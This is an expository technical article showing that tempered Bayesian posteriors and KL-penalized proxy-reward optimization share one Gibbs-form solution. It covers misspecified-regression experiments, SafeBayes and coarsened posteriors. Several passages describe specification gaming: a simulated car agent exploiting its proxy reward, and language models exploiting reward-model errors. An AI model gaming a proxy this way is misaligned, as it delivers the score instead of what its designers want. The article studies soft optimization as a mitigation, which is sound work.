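# Tempered Bayesian updating and the strength of proxy optimization

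## Updating beliefs and optimizing a proxy by the same formula

Tempered Bayesian updating raises the likelihood in Bayes' rule, the part through which the data enter, to a power other than one. A power below one weakens the influence of the data, and statisticians mostly choose it because they suspect that their model is wrong. Proxy optimization improves a system by a measurable score that stands in for what its designers care about. A common version, which developers use to fine-tune language models, adds a penalty for moving far from the system's starting behaviour. The two practices developed in different fields, but their solutions have the same mathematical form. The power that sets how much the data count in tempered updating corresponds to the number that sets how hard the system optimizes the proxy.

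### Bayes' rule and the wrong model

A Bayesian analysis concerns an unknown quantity, the parameter θ. For a coin, θ might be the probability of heads. The prior π(θ) spreads probability over the possible values of θ before any data arrive. The likelihood f(x | θ) is the probability of the observed data x if θ were the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one, and the result is the posterior:

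$$\pi(\theta \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, f(x \mid \theta)}{\int \pi(\theta')\, f(x \mid \theta')\, d\theta'}$$

The posterior is usually read as what one should now believe about θ. This reading assumes that the prior captures the analyst's beliefs exactly and that the likelihood matches how the data arose. Jewson (2026) argues in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that these assumptions almost never hold in practice. A model is misspecified when no value of θ reproduces the process that produced the data. As the sample grows, the influence of the prior fades, but the effect of a misspecified model generally remains.

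What a posterior under a wrong model can still learn depends on a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. With natural logarithms, the divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads 80% of the time is 0.223, and in the other direction it is 0.193. If the posterior settles on any distribution in a misspecified model, it settles on the one that minimizes the KL divergence from the true process (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*). Many papers call the corresponding value of θ "pseudo-true", but "best-in-model parameter" is a plainer name.

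### Turning the likelihood down

The tempered posterior puts an exponent η, the learning rate, on the likelihood:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\, f(x \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to one". At η = 1 the update is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. An exponent η between 0 and 1 gives a more spread-out posterior than Bayes' rule, and an exponent above 1 gives a more concentrated one. Researchers call the first kind of update warm and the second cold, terms borrowed from physics.

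Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses, and the prior on its probability of heads, θ, is uniform. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)². The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), where Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) and mean a/(a + b). Ordinary Bayes adds the 8 heads to a and the 2 tails to b, which gives Beta(9, 3), with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12. At η = 0.5 the likelihood becomes θ⁴(1 − θ), and the posterior is Beta(5, 2). Its mean is 0.71, closer to the prior mean of 0.5, and its standard deviation is 0.16. At η = 2 the posterior is Beta(17, 5), with mean 0.77 and standard deviation 0.09.

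In this example the exponent multiplies the counts, so at η = 0.5 ten tosses carry the weight of five. That is exactly right if, for instance, a faulty recorder logged every toss twice. The model is then misspecified, because it assumes ten independent tosses. The coin really landed heads four times and tails once, and ordinary Bayes on those five tosses gives Beta(5, 2), the same answer as η = 0.5 on the faulty log. This example was constructed so that η = 0.5 is correct. In real problems the number of duplicates is not given, and the model may be wrong for reasons unrelated to double counting.

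As η grows without limit, the posterior concentrates at 0.8, the observed share of heads. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) describe predictions close to the prior's for small exponents and close to those of the single best-fitting parameter for large ones. They also give a reason not to rely only on the best-fitting value. A coin that favours heads can still land tails on all n tosses, with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Someone using only that value would then predict tails on every future toss, which is the worst possible forecast, and any finite exponent would have done better.

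### Optimizing a stand-in

For many tasks, nobody can write down exactly what they want, so the designer uses a score that approximates it. This score is the proxy reward, and the gold reward is what the designer cares about. An agent trained on the proxy can fail at the intended task. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) trained an agent to drive a car in a small simulated valley, with rightward displacement as its proxy reward, and the car stayed up on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line.

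A system usually has some behaviour before anyone optimizes it. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Call this the base distribution, p(y), where y is an action or an answer. If the only aim is to maximize expected proxy reward, the best new distribution puts all of its probability on the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it happens even when the reward is perfect. The standard remedy is to subtract from the expected reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new distribution and the base, so that moving away from the base is worthwhile only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. A larger inverse temperature β weakens the penalty, which lets the new distribution move further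 from the base.

### One minimization, two solutions

Both formulas come out of the same small optimization problem. Start on the statistical side, with a loss ℓ(θ) that measures how badly θ fits the data. Instead of choosing one θ, choose a whole distribution ν over θ, and ask that it have a low expected loss while staying near the prior:

$$F(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\ell(\theta)] + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \pi)$$

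The candidate solution is the prior multiplied by an exponential of the loss and divided by a constant Z that makes it sum to one:

$$\nu^*(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell(\theta)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell(\theta)}$$

To check it, write out the divergence from an arbitrary ν to the candidate. The logarithm splits into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \nu^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \pi) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\ell(\theta)] + \log Z$$

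Dividing by η and rearranging gives

$$F(\nu) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \nu^*) - \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z$$

The last term does not depend on ν. The first is never negative and is zero only when ν = ν*, so ν* is the unique minimizer. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) gives essentially this argument in one line for η = 1.

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, ℓ(θ) = −log f(x | θ), then e^(−ηℓ) is f(x | θ)^η and the minimizer is the tempered posterior. When η = 1, the minimizer is the ordinary posterior given by Bayes' rule, a result that *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) credits within statistics to Arnold Zellner in 1988. Other losses give a general Bayesian posterior, which doesn't require a likelihood.

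For the reward side, replace the parameter θ by an answer y, the prior by the base distribution p(y), the loss by the negative of the proxy reward r(y), and η by β. Minimizing F is then the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, p)$$

and the solution is

$$\nu^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\beta\, r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{\beta\, r(y)}$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same result with calculus. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives log(ν(y)/p(y)) = β r(y) plus a constant. So if one answer scores a point higher than another, optimization multiplies the odds in its favor by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 2. Grünwald and van Ommen describe the learning rate in the same terms,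 with the odds of one parameter value over another growing exponentially with how much better it fits the data.

Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on one batch of data and then on another give the same posterior as updating on both at once, and they show that this forces the penalty to be the KL divergence. The reward formula has a matching property because exponentials multiply. Tilting the base by one reward and then tilting the result by a second, at the same β, gives the same distribution as tilting the base once by their sum.

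Physicists already knew the solution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory, where Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005) derived it independently, and notes that researchers on language-model fine-tuning largely rediscovered it. The parts of belief updating and proxy optimization correspond as follows.

| | Bayesian updating | Proxy optimization |
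|---|---|---|
| What receives probability | Parameter values θ | Actions or answers y |
| Starting distribution | Prior π(θ) | Base distribution p(y) |
| What moves it | Loss ℓ(θ), often −log-likelihood | Proxy reward r(y), with the sign flipped |
| Strength | Learning rate η | Inverse temperature β |
| Objective | Minimize expected loss + KL/η | Maximize expected reward − KL/β |
| Solution | π(θ) · exp(−η ℓ(θ)), rescaled | p(y) · exp(β r(y)), rescaled |
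| Strength zero | The prior | The base distribution |
| Strength without limit | Best-fitting parameter | Top-scoring answer |
| Possible fault | Model lacks the true process | Proxy differs from the gold reward |
| Default strength | η = 1, when the loss is −log-likelihood | None |

A likelihood is a probability, so its scale is fixed and η = 1 always means ordinary Bayesian updating. A reward has no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the optimized distribution unchanged, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward.

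### Three answers

Suppose, for example, that a language model can give three answers to a question. Their base probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5.

| Inverse temperature β | First answer (score 0) | Second answer (score 1) | Third answer (score 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
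| 2 | less than 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At β = 1, the third answer's weight is 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, compared with 0.79 for the second and 0.70 for the first. The weights total 2.97, so the third answer gets about half the probability, though the base model would give it only 1% of the time. Doubling β squares the factor e⁵, raising it from about 148 to about 22,000, and leaves the other two answers with almost no probability.

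The calculation does not show whether this result is good. The third answer may be excellent but unusual, or it may be a string of text that the scorer happens to overrate. Korbak and colleagues remark that a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, is always a proxy, and that language models optimized against such networks can exploit their errors.

A KL penalty is one form of soft optimization, which favours high-scoring actions without fully maximizing the score. Jessica Taylor proposed another, the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, takes the top slice that holds a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from the base distribution within that slice. At q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches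 zero it becomes a maximizer, so a smaller q, like a larger β, means stronger optimization.

In the three-answer case with q = 0.1, the third answer goes into the slice first and fills 0.01 of it. The second answer fills the remaining 0.09. Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.10 for the third answer, 0.90 for the second and 0 for the first.

The quantilizer depends only on how the answers rank. If the third answer's score rose from 5 to 10, its probability under the quantilizer would stay at 0.10, whereas under the KL penalty at β = 0.5 it would jump from 0.09 to 0.56. As Carey sets out, a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. So if every action has a hidden harm that is never negative, the expected harm under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times that under the base distribution, or at most ten times for q = 0.1.

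### A warning about notation

The word "temperature" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In physics, the exponent is the inverse of the temperature, so a higher temperature spreads probability out. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) follows this convention, with a temperature T and an exponent 1/T. McLatchie and colleagues instead call the exponent τ on the likelihood the temperature, so a higher temperature gives a sharper posterior. Jewson writes the same exponent as w.

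Researchers in Bayesian deep learning often apply the exponent to the prior as well as the likelihood. This makes no difference in the coin example, because a uniform prior raised to any power is still uniform, but it sharpens or flattens any other proper prior.

On the reward side, Korbak et al. and Fan multiply the KL penalty by β, which they call a temperature, so their exponent is r/β and their β is the inverse of the one here. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the exponent is βr, as in the formulas above. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), the inverse temperature of the reward is η, the letter statisticians use for the learning rate.

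Forgetting to invert the coefficient is an easy mistake and can cause a large error. A coefficient of 0.5 in the convention of Korbak and colleagues corresponds to β = 2 here, which gives the third answer in the three-answer example a probability of 0.99. Using β = 0.5 instead would give 0.09.

### What a shared formula does not settle

The algebra above holds for any loss and any reward, so it gives no reason to prefer one value of η or β to another. Statisticians have proposed reasons for choosing particular values of η, mostly for cases where the model is wrong, and a proxy reward looks a lot like a wrong model. Korbak and colleagues describe KL-penalized optimization as Bayesian inference, with the reward as the evidence. If the connection is more than a resemblance, the statisticians' reasons might also apply to choosing β.

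*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) distinguishes two things called posteriors. A belief posterior is a conditional belief derived from a joint probability model of parameters and data. A decision posterior is a rule for choosing at random among options, chosen because it does best on a stated criterion. The paper proves that a loss-based update is a belief posterior only when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Otherwise it is a decision posterior, and its learning rate is part of the problem's specification.

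An optimized distribution over answers seems to be a rule for choosing answers. The person who sets β is usually deciding what a system will do, while the person who sets η is often deciding what to believe. A proxy reward can also be wrong in ways that have no obvious counterpart in a sample of coin tosses. Is a reason for choosing η also a reason for choosing β when the reward is only a proxy?

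## Why a wrong model can call for a weaker update

Grünwald and van Ommen accept that a statistician who knows a model is wrong would usually do best to build a better one, but they point out that this often doesn't happen. Spam filters and simple models of word sequences rest on assumptions that their designers know to be false, yet they work because the model contains a parameter value that is good enough for the job. The case for η below 1 is that ordinary Bayesian updating can miss this value at sample sizes where it would easily find it if the model were correct, and a weaker update can find it.

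The main evidence is a set of simulations by Grünwald and van Ommen, reported in two versions. The 2014 version contains nearly all the experiments. For the 2017 version in *Bayesian Analysis*, they cut most of the experiments, rewrote the explanation and stated some claims more cautiously.

### A regression with too many easy points

Linear regression predicts an outcome Y from a list of covariates X₁, X₂ and so on, as a weighted sum plus random noise:

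$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j X_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The analyst in the simulation does not know how many covariates matter, so the model allows any number p from 0 to 50. It has a prior over p, a normal prior centred on zero for the weights, and a standard prior for the noise variance σ². Predictions average over the joint posterior of p, the weights and σ².

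Under each member of this model, the noise variance is the same at every value of the covariates. The 2014 experiments use one set of data that satisfies this assumption and one that violates it. In the correct-model data, the 50 covariates are independent standard normal variables, and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/40. In the wrong-model data, each observation independently has probability 1/2 of having Y and every covariate exactly zero. Otherwise, it is generated as before but with noise variance 1/20, which keeps the average noise variance at 1/40.

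The points at (0,0) look harmless because, unlike outliers, they lie exactly on the true regression line. The model also contains the true regression function. Its best parameter puts weight 0.1 on each of the first four covariates and zero on the rest, with σ² = 1/40. No other member of the model predicts with a lower squared error, and its σ² equals its average squared error. An analyst who suspected the noise assumption was wrong would therefore still have had good reason to use the model.

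With the correct model, standard Bayes did very well on every measure Grünwald and van Ommen used: squared error, the size of the most probable model, and how closely its implied errors matched its actual errors. Raising the maximum number of covariates from 50 to 100 changed almost nothing. With the wrong model, the posterior shifted toward larger and larger models as data came in. Until about 100 observations, the squared error, averaged over the predictions so far, was about three times the best attainable. The posterior was also overconfident, since its implied errors were smaller than its actual errors. These results are averages over 30 runs.

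Standard Bayes then recovered slowly. It needed many more observations to recover with 100 possible covariates than with 50, although the additional covariates were all useless. The same thing happened in ridge regression, where a single model uses all 50 covariates and the prior shrinks their weights towards zero.

The remedy was to keep the model and the prior but lower η to a value that a method called SafeBayes learned from the data. The squared error of SafeBayes fell from the start. To reach a given error, it needed about twice as many observations as with correct-model data, which is about as well as any method could do when half the observations carry almost no information. On the correct-model data it was slightly worse than standard Bayes. AIC, BIC and various forms of cross-validation, which are familiar ways of choosing the number of covariates, all had trouble with the easy points,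 and none matched SafeBayes below 150 observations.

### How an average can beat every member

A theorem that Andrew Barron proved in 1998 seems to rule this failure out. It shows that the total log loss of sequential Bayesian predictions is at most slightly higher than that of the best member of the model, and the proof does not require the model to be correct. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that a prediction gave to what then happened. In the regression experiment, the theorem allows an excess of about 3 log n plus a constant, or roughly 14 units over the first 100 observations.

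A low log loss ought to mean a low squared error. For any single member of the linear model the two are tied together:

$$\text{expected log loss} = \frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

So a member whose log loss is close to the best must also have a squared error close to the best. But Bayesian prediction averages the members, weighted by the posterior, and the equation does not apply to averages.

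A mixture of a model's members can predict better than any one of them. This happens in a model with only two coins, which Grünwald and van Ommen use for a related purpose. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, while the real coin is fair. Each member has an expected log loss of 0.916 per toss. An equal mixture of the two gives heads its true probability of 0.5 and has an expected log loss of 0.693. The mixture can beat both members because it is not in the model. If the model allowed every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, it would contain the fair coin, and no mixture could beat its best member.

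In regression, the mixture gains its advantage at the easy points, where all covariates are zero. Some members have many covariates, weights that fit chance patterns in the data, and a σ² that is too small. At the easy points the weights have no effect, so these members all predict nearly the same value with little noise. Elsewhere their predictions disagree, so the mixture is more spread out. The mixture's noise therefore varies with the covariates, as it does in the real data. No single member's noise can vary this way. But the mixture's average prediction away from zero is wrong.

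An example with invented numbers shows how this trade can lower the average log loss. Suppose the mixture's predictive variance at the easy points is 1/160, a quarter of the best member's 1/40. That lowers its log loss there by 0.69. At the other points, suppose its variance is also 1/40 but its mean prediction has a squared bias of 1/40. That raises its log loss there by 0.5. The two kinds of point are equally common, so the mixture's log loss per observation is about 0.1 lower than the best member's, but its squared error is 50% higher.

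Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The name comes from coding theory, where log loss measures the length of the code needed to store the data, so lower log loss means better compression. In their 2014 text, the term means that the Bayesian prediction has substantially lower log loss than the best distribution in the model. In 2017, they defined it as the posterior putting its probability on distributions that are much further from the truth, in KL divergence, than the average of those distributions.

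Hypercompression is also a sign that the prior or model is wrong. Suppose both were right, so that some θ drawn from the prior generated the data. The ratio of the Bayesian predictive probability of the data to their probability under θ would then average one. Because this ratio is never negative, it would exceed e^K with probability at most e^(−K). The Bayesian predictions would therefore beat θ by K units of log loss with probability at most e^(−K). In one run, by about the 90th observation, an event had occurred that had a probability below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion, under the model and prior.

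Not every wrong model has this problem. A model is convex, or closed under mixtures, if any average of its distributions is also in the model, so no average can beat the best member. For convex models, earlier results suggest that under weak conditions any η below 1 leads to the best-in-model parameter. The linear model with normal noise is not convex, because an average of normal distributions with different means is not normal. Making it convex would require allowing the noise to be any mixture of normal distributions, which is impractical.

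The experiment therefore contains something like a proxy and a goal. Bayesian updating improves log loss, while the analyst wants low squared error. The same single member of the model is best on both scores, but the scores rank predictions differently when the optimization reaches averages outside the model.

### How SafeBayes chooses the exponent

Lowering η helps only if one knows how far to lower it. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012 for choosing η, scores each candidate value by how well updating with it would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones.

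1. Fix a grid of learning rates. The main experiment used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which makes 25 values between 1 and about 0.004.
2. For one value of η, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 observations. For the first observation this is just the prior.
3. Compute the log loss of each parameter value on observation i, and average these losses over the tempered posterior.
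4. Add up the averages over all n observations.
5. Repeat for every η on the grid, and keep the one with the smallest total. In a tie, keep the largest.

In symbols, the total for a given η is

$$S(\eta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi_\eta(\cdot \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})}\big[-\log f(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big]$$

where z₁, …, z_{i−1} are the earlier observations. With 100 observations and 25 learning rates, the procedure needs 2,500 posteriors. The priors in these experiments have closed-form posteriors, which makes that cheap.

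The order of operations in step 3 matters. Step 3 takes logarithms and then averages, which gives E[−log f]. A more obvious method would average the predictions first, which gives −log E[f]. Choosing η by the total of −log E[f] amounts to empirical Bayes, the standard practice of setting a tuning number to the value that makes the observed data most probable. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried this, the chosen η was close to 1 and the predictions did not improve.

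Empirical Bayes fails here because it scores the averaged predictions, which benefit from hypercompression. In the experiment, the total log loss of the Bayesian predictions near η = 1 was lower than that of the best single member, so the criterion favoured the behaviour that ruined the squared error. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to all observations but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for each observation. It failed in the same way when scored by log loss but chose η well when scored by squared error, which supports the diagnosis that log loss on averaged predictions is at fault.

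Taking the logarithm before averaging removes the reward. The score in step 3 is an average of the log losses of single members, so in expectation it cannot be lower than the loss of the best member. In the invented numbers above, a member with σ² = 1/160 and correct weights gains 0.69 at every point from its smaller variance but loses 3 at half of them, so it is worse than the best member by about 0.8 per observation. An η can score well in step 4 only if its posterior puts most of its probability on members that are each nearly as good as the best, and those members also have low squared error.

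The difference between the two ways of scoring is the mixability gap:

$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[-\log f(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big] - \Big(-\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[f(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big]\Big)$$

This gap is never negative. It is zero when all parameter values with appreciable posterior weight give the same probability to the next observation, and large when those probabilities differ widely. In the two-coin model with even odds, it is 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223.

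The two coins also show why SafeBayes adds up the whole sequence of losses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. A fair coin can easily land heads 55 times in 100 tosses, which gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, for the 0.8 coin over the equally bad 0.2 coin. The posterior then looks certain and the gap is nearly zero. But as the tosses go on, the numbers of heads and tails keep becoming equal, and each time the gap rises to 0.223 again. The total gap should grow roughly as √n. For a simplified class of models, Grünwald and van Ommen prove that a Bayesian who trusts the model expects the total to grow more slowly than any power of n. A large total gap is therefore a sign of misspecification that the final posterior alone would not reveal. Ziheng Yang conjectured in 2007 that this kind of unwarranted certainty explains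 overconfident results in the Bayesian reconstruction of evolutionary trees.

For η below 1, S(η) splits in a similar way into a tempered version of the ordinary log loss, −(1/η) log E[f^η], and a corresponding mixability gap. This split explains where the minimum of S(η) lies. The first term falls as η rises because the data count for more. The second is small at low η and can become large when η is too high. In the main experiment, at 100 observations, the gap rose sharply around η = 0.5, and SafeBayes chose a value near 0.4 in most runs.

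A variant of SafeBayes replaces the averaged loss with the log loss of a single member of the model, the one at the posterior mean, which also keeps the score inside the model. Neither version clearly won in the 2014 experiments, since the variant was better on squared error and the original was better calibrated about its own errors. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compared several rules for choosing η and found that the original version did better in its examples.

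### What a smaller exponent changes

In ridge regression with a normal prior on the weights, the posterior mean at learning rate η equals the ordinary Bayesian posterior mean under a prior with η times the variance. Setting η = 0.25 therefore gives the same mean weights as cutting the prior variance to a quarter. This keeps the weights on useless covariates closer to zero, so the model is less able to fit chance patterns in the data.

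Grünwald and van Ommen's tests of several other priors only partly support the explanation that the original prior was too loose. With a prior that Adrian Raftery and colleagues had recommended for regression, standard Bayes worked well when half the points were easy. When the share of easy points rose to 75%, the failure returned with errors 20 times larger than before, while SafeBayes still worked. The equivalence between η and the prior also holds only for the weights. Changing η and changing the prior treat the noise variance differently, so they lead to different levels of confidence.

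In the 2017 version, Grünwald and van Ommen give a deeper reason why tempering can work. With a suitable η, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model, one without the harmful kind of misspecification. Wu and Martin set out the construction. Take the true distribution p* and the best-in-model parameter θ̃, and define new densities

$$f^{(\eta)}_{\theta}(x, y) = p^*(x, y)\left(\frac{f(y \mid x, \theta)}{f(y \mid x, \tilde{\theta})}\right)^{\eta}$$

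At θ = θ̃ the ratio is one, so the new model contains the true distribution. In Bayes' rule, p* and the denominator do not depend on θ and cancel, which leaves the prior times f^η. This only requires η to be small enough that each new density integrates to at most one.

Suppose the real coin in the two-coin model lands heads 60% of the time, so the 0.8 coin is the better of the two members. Under the formula, the 0.8 coin becomes a 0.6 coin, and the 0.2 coin gets probability 0.6/4^η for heads and 0.4 × 4^η for tails. These add up to one when 4^η = 1.5, or η = 0.29, which turns the 0.2 coin into a 0.4 coin. Tempering the wrong model {0.2, 0.8} at 0.29 is therefore the same as using ordinary Bayes on {0.4, 0.6}, which contains the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin by 1.5, instead of by 4 as it would without tempering.

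| True probability of heads | η that turns {0.2, 0.8} into a correct model | Odds factor for each head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 9 |

Wrong models do not always need weaker updates. In the last row, the real coin lands heads 90% of the time. The model is just as misspecified, but it understates the evidence in each toss, so the matching exponent is above 1. The table also shows that the right value of η depends on the true probability, which the analyst does not know, so SafeBayes has to learn η from data.

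In this example, tempering changes how certain the posterior is but not which coin it favours. In the regression experiment, tempering can also change which model is ahead, because the prior favours small models and small weights, and a weaker update preserves that preference until the data can justify larger ones.

Discounting the data slightly can help even when the model is right. Several theorems guarantee under weak conditions that the tempered posterior converges to the truth for any η below 1, but require much stronger conditions at η = 1. Wu and Martin report the usual intuition that the ordinary posterior can track the data too closely, and that a fractional power discounts the data slightly. Grünwald and van Ommen were surprised to find that SafeBayes had a lower error than standard Bayes in the correct-model ridge experiment. They traced this to the prior, under which the expected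 weights were much larger than the true ones. When the true weights were drawn from the prior itself, no other method beat standard Bayes, and SafeBayes did only slightly worse.

### How contrived the example is

Half of the observations in the main experiment are identical, which anyone who plotted the data would notice. In the 2014 text, Grünwald and van Ommen call the data "evilly chosen" and say that someone who had looked at them would probably have picked another model. They reply that milder versions of the same problem may be hard to see, and they ran experiments on several.

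| Change to the wrong-model data | Standard Bayes |
|---|---|
| Easy points are a quarter of the data | Same trouble, milder and shorter |
| Easy points vary, at a fifth of the usual scale | Same trouble, on a smaller scale |
| Easy points elsewhere on the regression line | No real difference from the main experiment |
| True weights ten times larger | Errors similar to SafeBayes; right model shortly after n = 50 |

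As the last row shows, when the signal is strong compared with the noise, the data are clear enough that the useless covariates do little harm. In large enough samples, the choice of η often hardly affects predictions. The argument for a lower η applies mainly to moderate samples, weak signals and many parameters.

There is less evidence from real data. In 2014, the only such test Grünwald and van Ommen could cite was a 2013 master's thesis by L. Jansen, in which standard Bayes did somewhat better on most data sets than a method resembling SafeBayes. They objected that this method was a hybrid that had also failed on their simulated data, so the thesis did not really test SafeBayes. By 2017, they could cite work by Rianne de Heide that found several real data sets on which SafeBayes did substantially better than standard Bayes. Her results show that the problem can arise outside simulations,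 but not how often it does.

The experiments do not prove the "inconsistency" in the title of Grünwald and van Ommen's 2017 paper. A method is inconsistent if it fails to reach the best answer even with unlimited data. With at most 50 or 100 covariates, standard Bayes did reach the best answer, as expected from a theorem by Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker. The paper's claim concerns a model with unlimited covariates, which cannot be simulated. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they have no formal proof. They argue from the trend between 50 and 100 covariates, from the failure of De Blasi and Walker's conditions in the unlimited case, and from an earlier proof by Grünwald and John Langford for a more artificial classification problem. They add that a serious problem remains at finite sample sizes even if it is not called inconsistency, and the experiments do establish this weaker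 claim.

The theory behind SafeBayes does not cover the experiment either. Grünwald's 2012 theorem assumes that the density ratio between any two distributions in the model is bounded, which is false for normal distributions. It also applies to the average of the posteriors after each observation, while an analyst would normally use the last one. Grünwald and van Ommen expected later proofs to remove the bound, citing work by Grünwald and Nishant Mehta, and suspected that the averaging was only an artifact of the proof. In their simulations, averaging improved standard Bayes but left it far from competitive with SafeBayes.

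SafeBayes also has practical drawbacks. Because it predicts the data in sequence, the η it returns depends on their order, even when the order is meaningless. The first few predictions can also be so bad that they dominate the total loss. In *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, Grünwald and van Ommen say that Bayesian inference has some misspecification problems that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle. Wu and Martin likewise found examples in which the misspecification was too severe for any of the selection rules they compared.

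There is also a philosophical objection, because a strict Bayesian uses the same posterior for every purpose and Grünwald and van Ommen do not. In their view, someone who wants to compress data should keep η = 1, because compression is measured by log loss and standard Bayes does well on it even under a wrong model. Someone who wants low squared error may need a smaller η on the same data. They defend this as honest for an analyst who trusts a model in some respects but not in others. The choice of η then depends on the purpose of the inference as well as on the data and the model.

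### Data that are only nearly right

In the regression experiment, the best-in-model parameter is the right answer, and standard Bayes is too slow to reach it. In other cases, the best-in-model parameter is the wrong answer. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an outcome has probability exactly 1/2, but small recording errors shift the observed frequency from 1/2 to 0.51, which becomes the best-in-model value. With enough data, the standard posterior will concentrate near 0.51 and rule out 1/2, solely because of the recording errors.

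Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that the model generated ideal data that nobody sees, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted copy. Ordinary Bayes conditions on the ideal data being identical to the observed data, which is false if there was any corruption. Miller and Dunson instead condition on what the analyst believes, that the two are close, and call the result a coarsened posterior.

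To measure closeness they use the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the ideal ones, and require it to be smaller than some tolerance R. The analyst rarely knows R, so it gets a prior of its own, an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. A large α expresses confidence that the corruption is small. Under this prior, the probability that R exceeds a divergence d is e^(−αd), so the coarsened posterior is

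$$\pi(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_{\text{observed}} \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{ideal}})} \,\Big|\, \theta\Big]$$

rescaled to sum to one.

For a very large sample, the ideal frequencies are almost the same as the probabilities under θ. The divergence is then a constant minus the average log-likelihood of the observed data, and the exponential becomes the likelihood raised to the power α/n. For a smaller sample, the ideal frequencies also fluctuate around the probabilities under θ. This sampling error has variance of order 1/n, and the tolerance acts as a further error with variance of order 1/α. Adding the two gives 1/n + 1/α, as if the analyst had 1/(1/n + 1/α) observations. Spread over n actual observations, that is an exponent of

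$$\eta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}$$

With α = 100 the exponent falls quickly as data accumulate.

| Observations n | Exponent η | Effective sample size nη |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99 |

The posterior never becomes sharper than 100 observations would make it, however much data arrive. Miller and Dunson note that earlier work on tempering used a fixed power, whereas theirs goes to zero as the number of observations grows. They consider it appropriate that the posterior never settles on a single value, because one cannot learn what the corruption was from more corrupted data.

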